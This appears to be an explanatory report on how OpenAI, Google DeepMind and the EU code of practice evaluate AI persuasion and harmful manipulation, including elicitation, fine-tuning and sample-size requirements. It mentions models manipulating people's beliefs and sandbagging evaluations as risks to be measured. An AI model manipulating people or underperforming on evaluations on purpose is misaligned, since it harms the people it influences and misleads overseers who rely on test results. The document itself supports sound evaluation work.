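In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from its main system for assessing severe risks when it released version 2 of its *Preparedness Framework* (2025). Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025) reports that the company would no longer specifically evaluate persuasive capabilities, although its recent models had reached "medium" risk. In its announcement, OpenAI said it would deal with persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, limits on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. The update also made sandbagging a research category, and OpenAI planned to develop better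 evaluations for it.

OpenAI's reason was that persuasion did not fit the framework's definition of severe harm. Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* quotes this argument and rejects it. Usage rules and investigations are a reasonable response to misuse of a model that runs on OpenAI's servers, but they do much less about an open model such as gpt-oss-120b, which anyone can download and fine-tune. They also do not measure how persuasive any model could become.

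Google DeepMind moved in the other direction in September 2025, when it added harmful manipulation to the dangerous capabilities it tracks (Google DeepMind, 2025). A representative told Axios that the new evaluations included human participants. Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), published in April 2026, was still the latest version the company listed at the end of July. A model reaches the framework's threshold for harmful manipulation if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts" and severe harm could reasonably result.

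The framework calls this threshold exploratory and doesn't specify how many points would count as substantial. It commits the company to seeking "appropriate scaffolding, inference compute, and other augmentations" in its evaluations, which allows fine-tuning but doesn't require it. In a note on AI research capabilities, the framework acknowledges that other groups may put much more effort into elicitation than the company puts into assessing risk. That concern applies at least as strongly to persuasion, because political campaigns and advertisers have plenty of reason to elicit persuasive ability.

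A study that Google DeepMind (2026) described in March measures changes in people's attitudes and behaviour, which is one of the hardest requirements to meet. The researchers randomly assigned participants to a condition with no AI, one with a model explicitly steered towards manipulation, or one with the model but without that steering. The company measures both how well manipulation works and how often the model attempts it, which helps to separate ability from willingness. Explicit steering can still fail to reveal an ability that only training would bring out.

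The European Union's code of practice comes closest to requiring fine-tuning. Its safety chapter concerns only the few companies with the most advanced models, according to the European Commission. Signing is voluntary, but CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that the chapter makes harmful manipulation one of four risks that providers must always assess. The code defines it as the "strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs" of large populations or powerful decision-makers, including through persuasion and personalised targeting.

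Signatories must use elicitation methods that minimise under-elicitation and the risk of sandbagging. Fine-tuning is only an example of such a method, alongside prompting, tools and extra computation. But signatories must also at least match the elicitation abilities of the relevant misusers. If a plausible misuser could fine-tune a model to manipulate people, an evaluation that relied on prompts alone would probably not meet that requirement.

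The code also lists adequate sample sizes and statistical power as signs of a sound evaluation, so a null result from a small sample would not count as reassurance. It considers at least 20 business days appropriate for evaluating most risks. That is enough time to run several thousand conversations, but waiting a month for a follow-up survey would already exceed the minimum.
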